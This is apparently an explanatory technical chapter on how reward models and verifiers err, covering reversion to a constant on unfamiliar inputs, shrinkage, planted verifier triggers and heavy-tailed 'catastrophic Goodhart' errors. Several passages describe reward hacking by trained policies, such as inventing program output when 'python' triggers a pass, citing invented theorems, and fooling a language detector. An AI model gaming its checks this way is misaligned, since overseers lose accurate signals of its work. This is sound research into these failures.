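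As the unfamiliarity score rose, the predictions came closer to the constant, fairly consistently across losses, architectures and kinds of shift. In the networks that predicted a standard deviation, the predicted value rose towards the spread of the training labels. This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs merely make all outputs smaller, because the predicted standard deviation should then have fallen.

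Kang and colleagues point out that both measures have limits. A test set made up of one common type of training example would get a high unfamiliarity score, even though the network would handle it well. Distances to the constant are comparable only between datasets with a similar mix of labels. The Amazon result deserves less weight than the others because the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could itself bring predictions closer to the constant.

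They also found two exceptions. Adversarial images of handwritten digits, which an algorithm had altered to mislead the network, produced predictions further from the constant than ordinary images did. Blurring faces moved the predicted ages towards the average, but adding speckled "impulse" noise made the network predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Evidently, predictions can move away from the constant when an unfamiliar input strongly displays a feature that the network uses.

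### Why bias terms take over

Each layer of a network multiplies the features it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a bias (a learned number that is the same for every input) and passes the result on. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few directions in the space of features, mostly those in which the features of training inputs point. The features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives a smaller result. Each later layer weakens the input's effect further, so by the last layers the biases account for most of the output.

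Suppose a reward model's final bias is 4 and a familiar option worth 9 adds a signal of 5. If the signal from an equally good but unfamiliar option shrinks to two-thirds of its size at each of three layers, about 30% of it is left. The signal is then about 1.5, and the prediction is about 5.5.

Kang and colleagues checked each step on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR10 photographs. As the rotation or noise increased, the signal in later layers weakened, and less of it lay in the directions that the weights amplify most. When they set the signal near the end of the network to zero, the biases alone gave an output close to the best constant prediction. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends. The two exceptions, adversarial changes and impulse noise, also fit the mechanism because both made the features stronger.

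The reason the biases should add up to the best constant is less obvious. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) finds that networks learn the average output early in training, before they make much use of the input, and that the bias terms drive this. Kang and colleagues give a partial proof for a simplified network with one bias at the end. That bias depends only on the labels of the training examples that the network classifies with the smallest margin. It approximates the best constant if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, but this isn't guaranteed.

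If a reward model learns from comparisons, the data do not determine which constant it reverts to on unfamiliar inputs, because its offset is arbitrary. Two equally unfamiliar responses still get similar scores, but whether an unfamiliar response outscores a familiar one may depend on incidental details of training.

### When predictions run off along a line instead

A network can also do the opposite and extend the trend at the edge of its training data. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so the resulting function consists of straight pieces. Nothing makes the function bend beyond the training data, so the last piece continues indefinitely.

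In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks to predict x² for x between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the ReLU network's predictions followed a straight line on each side, with roughly the slope they had reached at the edge. The tangent to x² at x = 3, for example, is 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, each with an output of at most 1, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU units, which are common in language models, and also gave a straight line on each side. It predicted about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,200 at x = −200, while the correct value at both is 40,000.

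All three networks' predictions were too low here, but linear extrapolation can also produce predictions that are far too high. Suppose a robot's true reward rises with its speed up to 3 metres per second and falls after that, and every training example is slower than 3 metres per second. A model that extends the rising line predicts the highest reward at the fastest speed available.

Rocha and colleagues accept both results and explain them by differences between the networks. A classifier's output probabilities are bounded, normalisation layers keep features from growing, and when a high-dimensional input is far from the training data, the output may depend on little more than the network's biases. A network that predicts an unbounded number from a few inputs, without normalisation, has none of these limits. Rocha and colleagues add that reversion may be the more dangerous failure in some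 respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling number than an absurd one.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves part of this for infinitely wide networks. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's outputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without it, some training sets make a ReLU network's predictions grow without bound. With a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network, predictions averaged over random starting weights stay within a finite limit on every input.

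They then trained ordinary networks to predict a structural property of proteins and tested them on proteins larger than any in the training data. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance, and a network without it explained 31%. On proteins of familiar size, all of them explained between 58% and 60%. However, a bounded prediction can still be wrong, and it need not be close to the best constant.

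Normalisation is probably not the main cause of reversion, because Kang and colleagues saw the signal weaken similarly in networks with and without it. The number of input dimensions may matter more. Ziomek and colleagues note that in very high dimensions most pairs of training inputs are almost perpendicular, so the condition they need to prove runaway predictions rarely holds. A chatbot's reward model has both high-dimensional inputs and normalisation layers, so its predictions are more likely to revert than to run away. A small network that scores a robot from a few sensor readings is more likely to make predictions that run away linearly.

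### When shrinkage changes the choice

The effect on decisions is easiest to see if we write the shrunken prediction as

k·r + (1 − k)·c,

where r is the true reward, c is the constant, and k is the share of the difference from c that survives. At k = 1 the prediction is correct and at k = 0 it is c for everything. If k and c are the same for every option, this is an affine error with scale k and offset (1 − k)c, so the best option still has the highest prediction as long as k is above zero.

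If k differs between options, the order can change. Suppose c = 4, the model predicts familiar options correctly, and k = 0.3 for unfamiliar ones.

| Unfamiliar option | Its prediction | Familiar rival | Option chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worth 9 | 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5 | worth 6 | familiar | 3 |
| worth 0 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | worth 2 | unfamiliar | 2 |

The model underrates good unfamiliar options and overrates bad ones. An unfamiliar option beats a familiar one worth f only if its true reward exceeds

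c + (f − c)/k.

An unfamiliar option must be worth more than 10.7 to beat a familiar option worth 6, but only more than −2.7 to beat a familiar option worth 2. The agent therefore chooses unfamiliar options too rarely when it has a good familiar option and too often when its familiar options are poor. It always ranks two options correctly if one is worth more than c and the other less, because shrinkage never moves a prediction past c.

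The error is (1 − k)(c − r), so the model overrates only options worth less than c. If c is no higher than the lowest possible reward, the model cannot overrate anything. With c = 0, the worthless unfamiliar option gets 0 and loses to the familiar option's 2. But the option worth 9 now gets only 2.7, and the agent passes over more good unfamiliar options.

If an unfamiliar input reveals little about its true reward, the best estimate is close to the average for such inputs, even though this underrates some good options. Suppose unfamiliar options with a prediction of 5.5 are worth 5.5 on average, and this one happened to be worth 9. Choosing the familiar option worth 6 was still the right decision given the information available. Shrinkage does avoidable harm if the model's predictions reflect the difference in quality but understate it, or if c differs from the average worth of the unfamiliar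 options the policy encounters. Such a mismatch in c is likely when those options are mostly bad and c comes from training data that were mostly good.

### What uniform shrinkage costs when predictions are noisy

Even if k and c are the same for every option, shrinkage makes the choice less reliable when the predictions also contain noise that does not shrink. Suppose two options differ by 1 in true reward, and each prediction has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between the two predictions then averages k and has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.28.

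| k | Average predicted gap | Chance of choosing the right option | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.98% | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 96% | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 86% | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 64% | 0.36 |

Rescaling the scores afterwards doesn't help, because it enlarges the noise as well. The problem comes from noise that enters after the signal has shrunk, for example when a language model acts as the judge and samples a different rating each time. Noise in the features doesn't cause it, because that noise weakens along with the signal as both pass through the layers.

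Rounding has a similar effect. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter model to rate 240 generated videos from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged 4.75, more than a point above the human average, and had a standard deviation of only 0.20. In a test on 240 pairs of videos, the model gave both videos the same rating in 182 pairs. *RewardVerse* then calculated an average rating from the probabilities that the model gave to each of the five digits. With these averages, only one pair tied and the model ranked 79.5% of the others correctly, so the probabilities contained much of the information that rounding had removed.

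A wider spread of scores does not guarantee better rankings, though. Giving the model explicit marking criteria increased the standard deviation of these averages from 0.26 to 0.47, but accuracy fell to 75.4%. The researchers did not test whether the videos were unfamiliar to the model, and compressed scores can have other causes.

With a KL penalty, a low k also keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, as any reduction in the scale of the reward does. This may be a sensible precaution on prompts that the reward model's training data covers poorly, but GRPO's normalisation largely removes the effect.

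### The abstention experiment

A designer can also choose the rewards so that shrinkage leads to caution. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which an agent sees a CIFAR10 photograph and either names one of ten classes or abstains. It earns +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A reward model predicts the reward for each of the 11 actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

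With equally common classes, any given class is right for a tenth of the photographs. The best constant prediction for naming it is therefore

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

The constant c for abstaining is 0. As a photograph becomes less familiar, all ten predictions for naming a class move towards −3.5, while the prediction for abstaining stays at 0. The choice can change even when k is the same for all 11 actions, because c differs between abstaining and naming a class.

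The agent can become cautious even when the photograph leaves no doubt about the answer. The right class has a true reward of 1, so its shrunken prediction is

k × 1 + (1 − k) × (−3.5) = 4.5k − 3.5.

This is positive only if k is above 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78. Below that, the agent abstains on a question it could have answered correctly. When the answer is uncertain, the expected reward for naming a class is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, where p is the chance that the class is right, so an agent with perfect predictions should name a class if p exceeds 80%. Shrinkage raises this threshold to 0.1 + 0.7/k, which is about 88% at k = 0.9.

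The researchers ran the comparison on CIFAR10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets. One alternative was a standard classifier trained to predict the right class. Abstaining was never the right label in its training data, so its best constant prediction gives abstaining a probability of zero. The other was an oracle that abstained whenever its confidence fell below the best threshold. The researchers calibrated its confidence on the unfamiliar test data, which they did not use to train the other two methods.

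On familiar images, the reward model, the oracle and the classifier earned similar rewards. As the images became less familiar, the reward model and the oracle abstained more often, while the classifier almost never did. The gap between the reward model and the lower-scoring classifier grew, and it was large compared with the amount by which the reward model fell short of the oracle.

However, the experiment doesn't show that predicting rewards is better than classifying. An ordinary classifier could also abstain whenever its highest probability is below 80%, and on unfamiliar photographs its probabilities move towards 10% per class. The experiment tested this rule only with the oracle's extra calibration. Kang and colleagues say they aimed to show how the constant affects decisions, not to find the best method of abstaining.

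The caution also depends on the data. The constant for an action is the average reward recorded for it, and −3.5 assumes that the records cover every class for every photograph. Suppose instead that the records come from a competent system that named the right class 90% of the time. The average reward for naming a class would be

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5,

which is more than abstaining earns. The same kind of reward model would then name a class on photographs it could not interpret. The records would give a cautious default only if the system had been right less than 80% of the time.

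### Tests on language-model reward models

For a reward model that starts from a pretrained language model, c appears to depend on the training examples that were unfamiliar to the pretrained model. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained Llama 2 7B to predict whether answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions were correct (1) or not (0). They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model had done badly on it before this training. They made two versions of the training data. In both, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one version and all wrong in the other.

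As new questions became less familiar, the predictions moved towards 1 in the first version and towards 0 in the second. The default was thus the average label of the unfamiliar training examples, not of the whole dataset. If 20% of the examples were unfamiliar and all correct, and half of the rest were correct, the average over the whole dataset would be 0.6, but the model would revert to 1. A designer can therefore change c by changing the labels or the selection of unfamiliar examples.

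The researchers applied this to a harder task, writing biographies and plot summaries. The reward was +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one, so an uncertain fact is worth including only if it is at least 60% likely to be true. They trained a standard reward model on texts by GPT-3.5, a stronger model that could correctly state many facts Llama could not. If, say, 80% of the facts unfamiliar to Llama were true, their average reward would be 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = +1, and the reward model would learn to reward unfamiliar facts in general, including invented ones.

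They trained a second, "conservative" reward model on texts written by Llama itself. Llama made many mistakes on unfamiliar subjects, so those examples had mostly low rewards. On held-out texts about unfamiliar subjects, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward and the conservative one didn't. The table shows the average share of true facts in texts by the language models they then trained.

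| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two models trained by reinforcement learning wrote about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward model wrote far fewer false ones. The lower default may not explain the whole difference, because the conservative reward model was also trained on texts more like those it later scored, which should improve its predictions whatever its default is.

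Two other studies measured the gaps between scores instead of the scores themselves. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward model for English summaries, which picked the better summary 72.3% of the time. Translating the source texts into French, Spanish or German lowered its accuracy only to 70.3%, while translating the summaries lowered it to 65.7%. This is a problem for choosing between responses, because shrinkage that varies between responses does more harm than shrinkage that varies between prompts.

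They also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the summaries. As the summaries became more garbled, accuracy fell first while the gaps between scores stayed wide, so the model was overconfident. The gaps narrowed sharply only when the summaries were very garbled. Moderately unfamiliar responses therefore seem more dangerous than very unfamiliar ones, because the gaps between their scores are still wide despite the errors. The narrowing is weaker evidence of shrinkage than it looks, because two summaries made almost entirely of random words may really be about equally bad.

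Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained reward models from six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Among models with the usual design, which adds a scoring layer to a language model, those trained on chat had an average gap between the scores of two responses of 1.01 on familiar kinds of chat and 0.81 on mathematics and code. For those trained on mathematics, the gap fell from 1.60 on mathematics to 0.76 on chat and code, where accuracy was 50.5%, no better than guessing. The researchers divided each gap by the standard deviation of the scores on the same test set, which would cancel any uniform shrinkage, so these numbers do not estimate k. They show that differences between responses to the same prompt became smaller relative to the overall variation in scores.

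Together, these results make shrinkage plausible for language-model reward models, but only the experiments by Kang, Wallace and colleagues show directly which value the predictions approach. Those experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so anyone working with a current reward model should measure its shrinkage rather than assume it.

### When the agent chooses which unfamiliar states to enter

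As shown earlier, if the agent can choose its state, an offset attached to a state acts as an extra reward for being there. In a task with many steps, the offset (1 − k)c can therefore make the agent seek or avoid unfamiliar states.

Suppose a robot can stay in a familiar room, where the reward is 2 per step, or move permanently to an unfamiliar room, where the reward is 0. With c = 4 and k = 0.3, the model predicts a reward of 2.8 per step in the unfamiliar room. At γ = 0.9, the return is ten times the reward per step, so the predicted returns are 20 for staying and 28 for moving. The robot moves and loses a true return of 20. In a one-step choice with the same rewards, it would lose only 2.

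A low constant causes a different problem, because the agent avoids unfamiliar states, so nobody collects data about them and they stay unfamiliar. A high constant leads the agent to those states, and if someone records the true rewards there, retraining the model corrects the error. A high constant can therefore be useful while collecting data, much like the optimistic starting estimates described earlier, but it is dangerous in a finished system that no longer learns.

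In algorithms that learn long-run values, the value network may also revert to a constant in unfamiliar states. Its training targets include its own predictions for later states, so the constant can change during training, and an error in one state can spread to the states that lead to it. Kang and colleagues tested only one-step decisions and left tasks with several steps, including how common learning algorithms behave on them, to future work.

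### Estimating k and c

To find out whether shrinkage could change a policy's choices, one can fit a scale and offset separately for familiar and unfamiliar options, using trusted scores for both. If the lines are a₁r + b₁ for familiar options and a₂r + b₂ for unfamiliar ones, then

k = a₂/a₁ and c = (b₂ − b₁)/(a₁ − a₂).

Dividing by a₁ allows for a reward model whose scale is arbitrary even on familiar inputs. For example, if the lines are 0.5r + 10 and 0.15r + 11.4, then k = 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 and c = 1.4/0.35 = 4. The two lines cross at a true reward of c. The model scores familiar options above equally good unfamiliar ones when their true reward is greater than c, and below them when it is less.

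If k is close to 1, the estimate of c is unreliable because the lines are almost parallel. The difference between the lines' offsets then directly measures how much the model favours one group. A value of k well above 1, or residuals that grow steadily with distance from the training data, suggests that the model is extrapolating linearly.

The unfamiliar sample needs both good and bad options, because the slope is hard to estimate from options of similar quality. Noise in the trusted scores flattens the fitted line, so if experts are less consistent on unfamiliar material, the estimate of k will be too low even when the reward model is fine.

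Sorting the options into two groups requires a measure of unfamiliarity that does not depend on the reward model's scores. Two such measures are the classifier used by Kang and colleagues and the pretrained model's error rate on a question. LeVine and colleagues tried a measure based on the scores alone, which treats a pair of responses as unfamiliar if both scores are low. It ranked a pair of translated summaries as less familiar than an original pair 73% of the time. But it can't distinguish an unfamiliar response from a bad one, and it fails if the model reverts to a high score on unfamiliar responses.

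If k is low but the residuals are small, the model still distinguishes good unfamiliar options from bad ones, and subtracting (1 − k)c from its predictions and dividing by k reverses the shrinkage. For the prediction of 5.5, this gives (5.5 − 2.8)/0.3 = 9, the true reward. Dividing by 0.3 also makes any noise more than three times larger. If the residuals are large, it is better to estimate the average true reward of unfamiliar options at each predicted score and use that average to compare them with familiar ones.

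## Errors tied to particular states or responses

The most dangerous errors inflate the scores of a recognisable kind of response that the policy can learn to produce. Suppose a verifier gives right answers an average score of 0.7 and most wrong answers 0.1, but gives 0.8 to wrong answers that cite an invented theorem. No scale and offset can remove this error, because all wrong answers have a true reward of 0 and an affine function of the true reward would give them all the same score.

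When few answers cite an invented theorem, the error barely affects the usual measures of the verifier's quality. If half the policy's answers are right and 1% cite an invented theorem, the verifier judges 79.3% of answers correctly, compared with 80% if it treated all wrong answers alike. J, the pass rate of right answers minus that of wrong ones, drops from 0.6 to 0.586. But the policy with the highest expected score always cites an invented theorem, so all its answers are wrong.

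Training against this verifier helps at first. The table shows the best policy under a KL penalty as β falls and the penalty gets weaker.

| β | Invented theorems | Average score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.41 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.57 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.70 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 13% | 0.71 | 87% |
| 0.02 | 75% | 0.77 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 0.80 | 0.2% |

As β falls to about 0.1, the policy raises its score mainly by giving fewer ordinary wrong answers, which also raises the true reward. Below that value, almost the only way to score higher is to replace right answers with invented theorems.

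*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage where a higher score means a lower true reward. It describes a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then fell.

The true reward can also fall from the start if the error favours an output that is already common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two reward models on a handful of possible outputs. Both have a largest error of 0.9. The first overrates outputs that are bad but rare, and as optimisation gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. The second overrates a common output most, and the true reward falls straight away. Limiting the search to policies with one adjustable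 parameter kept the true reward at 0.60 with the first model, but it still fell to 0.04 with the second.

### Experiments with planted triggers

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a verifier to see which ones a policy would learn to exploit. They trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can check every answer exactly. They then introduced errors by adding one rule at a time to the verifier. For example, one rule passed every response containing the word "python", whatever its answer.

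Training ran for 500 steps of a version of GRPO, with new questions at every step and four responses per question. The table shows the percentage of 500 new questions that each model answered correctly on its first try. Before training, the Qwen model answered 20.6% correctly and the OLMo model 16.2%.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of wrong answers pass, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
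| Half of right answers fail, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Right answers in a common format fail | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Wrong answers within 10% of the right one pass | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Responses containing "Certainly" pass | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Responses containing "python" pass | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Wrongly rejecting answers in one format did little harm because the models learned to avoid that format. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified. Both models still learned arithmetic, but later.

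Passing wrong answers did much more harm. When the verifier passed answers that were nearly right, almost every response passed by about step 50. GRPO then had no reward differences within a group to learn from, so accuracy stopped rising.

The two trigger words affected accuracy differently because they came with different behaviour. Models rewarded for "Certainly" began their responses with the word and mostly went on to do the sum correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and made up its output instead of doing the arithmetic, so their accuracy collapsed.

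Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger. They compute each response's advantage from the true rewards and average it over the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means these responses are better than average. They tested this with OLMo3-7B on 51 three-word phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of responses before training. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

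| Phrase that passes | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The first two phrases are part of correct working, so the model used them increasingly often until every response passed and learning stopped. "Let me verify" was less common and came with worse answers, so the model dropped it before the error did much harm. "Reason step by" was common enough for training to reinforce it, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

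The harm therefore depends on the policy as well as the verifier. A Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the same rule had no effect on it. A lower overall error rate also doesn't guarantee a better result. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided rule pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

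They also made the triggers unreliable. When "python" earned a pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. The Qwen model's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. When the trigger worked only half the time, neither model exploited it and training was almost normal.

Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage depends only on the true rewards, so making the trigger less reliable doesn't change it. A simpler explanation compares the average scores. If the trigger works with probability f and the answers that come with it are right with probability t, responses containing it score

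t + (1 − t)f

on average. Made-up program output is almost never right, so t is close to 0 and the score is about f. Ordinary working scores s, the chance that it gives the right answer. At f = 0.5, the trigger therefore pays only until the model gets half the sums right by ordinary working. At f = 0.8 it pays for much longer, and at f = 1 it always pays.

Including "Certainly" increases reward at any f above zero, because it doesn't make the answers worse. But among responses that contain it, right answers score 1 and wrong ones score f, so J is 1 − f. Learning can continue unless f = 1, which fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that less reliable triggers gave better results.

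The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But all the experiments used one arithmetic task and rules the researchers chose, and a real verifier may have several faults at once.

Studies of real verifiers show similar failures. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which a language model was the judge and 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses. In another study, weak unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. *CriticHack* (2026) found that a visual reward model for robots could look accurate overall but be wrong on the cases that optimisation makes more common.

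### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues explain mathematically why some errors affect training and others don't. They study a single prompt with a finite set of responses. The policy gives each response a probability that depends on its features, and training follows the exact gradient of the expected score in very small steps. In the simplest case, where responses share no features, the earlier gradient formula applies, so a response's logit changes in proportion to its probability and to how far its score is above or below the average.

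The formula suggests that two kinds of error are benign. The first is an error on a response that scores below the policy's initial average. Such a response generally loses probability, so the size of the error makes little difference unless the response is actually the best one or shares features with responses that score well. The second is an error on a response that the policy hardly ever gives, because that response's logit hardly changes.

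For improbable responses, they prove a limit on the harm. Suppose the reward model is wrong only on a set of responses, by at most Δ, and training lasts for a time T, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. If the policy's initial probability of giving any of these responses is at most

2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T)),

where B is the length of the longest feature vector, then training on the wrong scores and training on the true rewards lead to nearly the same policy. The two policies' probabilities for any set of responses differ by at most ε up to time T.

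This guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer, and a rare error that is harmless in a short run can ruin a long one. With Δ = 1, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the initial probability must be below about one in a million for T = 1 and one in 24 billion for T = 2. The invented theorems, at 1%, are far too common for the guarantee to apply.

An error that underrates a mediocre response can even help. In one of Shang and colleagues' examples, the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy initially gives the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, the average reward is −0.44, so by the formula the mediocre response's logit rises 26 times as fast as the best one's. Once the mediocre response has almost all the probability, the average is close to 0.8. The best response is then only 0.2 above average and still rare, so progress almost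 stops.

If the reward model scores the mediocre response at −1 instead, only the best response is above average, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the initial policy gives the best response a low enough probability. The result assumes that responses share no features. If the best and mediocre responses are similar, learning one can help the policy learn the other, and the mediocre response may not slow training.

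By the same argument, a reward model that overrates a bad response can slow training even if it scores the best response higher. If the bad response is common and the reward model scores it at 0.8, the policy can get stuck on it just as it did on the mediocre response.

Shang and colleagues tested a practical consequence by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. They compared partial credit, which gave half a point for each instruction followed, with an all-or-nothing reward, which gave one point only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could learn only that one with partial credit but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work.

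Withholding partial credit is risky if the policy almost never gets everything right, because it then has almost no successes to learn from. In some of the tests, partial credit worked where all-or-nothing rewards failed. Shang and colleagues also cite a study that got better results on very hard tasks by starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing rewards.

They also used the theory to adjust ranking accuracy. The new measure doesn't count a wrongly ranked pair as an error if the worse response scores below the policy's average. For example, if the better response scores 2.5, the worse one 2.8 and the policy's average is 3, training will probably make both less likely, so the mistake may not matter. Another version gives more weight to responses that the policy is likely to produce.

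To test these measures, they trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as the true reward. Forgiving low-scoring mistakes usually improved the correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward, and helped choose a better reward model. Weighting by probability didn't consistently help. No measure's correlation exceeded 0.4, and some were negative.

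Shang and colleagues suggest that benchmark accuracy can predict training results poorly because rankings give little information about the size of the gaps between rewards, and because benchmarks often lack the prompts and responses that matter in training. Accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark predicted the results much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts. Shang and colleagues' theory leaves out sampling noise, tasks with several steps, and how training on one prompt changes the responses to another.

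### Rare but extreme errors

A KL penalty limits how much probability the policy can move, but it may not limit the damage if a few responses have very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as the true reward plus an error and ask how often very large errors occur under the reference policy. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

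Consider a policy that follows the reference policy most of the time but, with probability 10/t, gives a response whose error is above t. These responses add at least 10 to its average score, whatever t is. If the reference policy gives them with probability q and the new policy gives them with probability p = 10/t, the KL divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The table compares a light tail, where q = exp(−t), with a heavy one, where q = exp(−√t). The last column uses another measure of the distance between policies, explained below.

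| t | p | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Rényi divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 0.67 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.26 | 22 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10.0 | 0.03 | 298 |

With the light tail, gaining the extra score always takes about 10 units of KL divergence. With the heavy tail, the divergence needed shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger and rarer. This is true even for an extra score of 1,000 or a million, so the penalised objective has no maximum. If the true reward is light-tailed, it barely changes, because the policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

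They also prove that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. The policy shifts toward good responses as well as ones the reward model overrates.

This result depends on independence, which Kwa and colleagues say real reward models probably violate. They give an example in which the true reward has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses worth between −1 and 1 have a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest have none. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But to score above 10, a response worth 1 needs an error of 4.5 standard deviations, whereas a response without error has to be 10 standard deviations better than average. Almost all the top scores therefore belong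 to mediocre responses. (The paper says that the average true reward of the selected responses approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because the better of these responses need less luck, but it still can't grow further.)

The same problem occurs in the invented-theorems example, even though none of the errors are extreme. The verifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot be heavy-tailed, but the error depends on the kind of response, and the policy still ends up always wrong. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why overoptimisation occurs in experiments even though reward models seem to have light tails.

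They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of thousands of random or generated texts were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts that the larger model would score very highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 and add more than 13 units of KL divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and both models are now old. Extreme scores seem less likely if a network's predictions revert to a constant on unfamiliar inputs than if they continue linearly.

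Readers of a forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that a policy can normally learn to give these extreme responses only if some of them occur during training, and that scores that large should be easy to spot. Kwa accepted the point and changed a statement that the problem could be "impossible" to detect to "difficult", but remained concerned about future training methods in which people might not be able to see such outliers.

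The discussion also covered other penalties. One caps how much more likely any action can become, which limits how much probability rare responses can gain. Another penalises changes in the states the agent visits instead of changes in its actions. For a car near a cliff, a slightly higher chance of one sharp turn is a small change in its actions but a large change in where it ends up. However, heavy-tailed errors remain a problem if the second penalty uses KL divergence.

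Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on large increases in probability. For the version in the table, known as order 2, it is

log(p²/q + (1 − p)²/(1 − q)).

The penalty now rises as the errors get rarer, so the policy can no longer gain score with almost no penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the expected score for a broad family of heavy tails, including the one in the table. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced extreme scores and kept scores closer to the true reward than a KL penalty did. The proven bound limits how much errors can inflate the score, but it doesn't guarantee a good policy.

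Extreme errors also matter for best-of-N sampling, where a few responses with very high scores can dominate the selection (*Best-of-Tails*, 2026). A designer can rule out unlimited errors by capping the scores, but this causes problems if the true reward has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. With capped rewards, it would treat all losses beyond the cap as equally bad.

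### Why wrong rewards can work in offline learning

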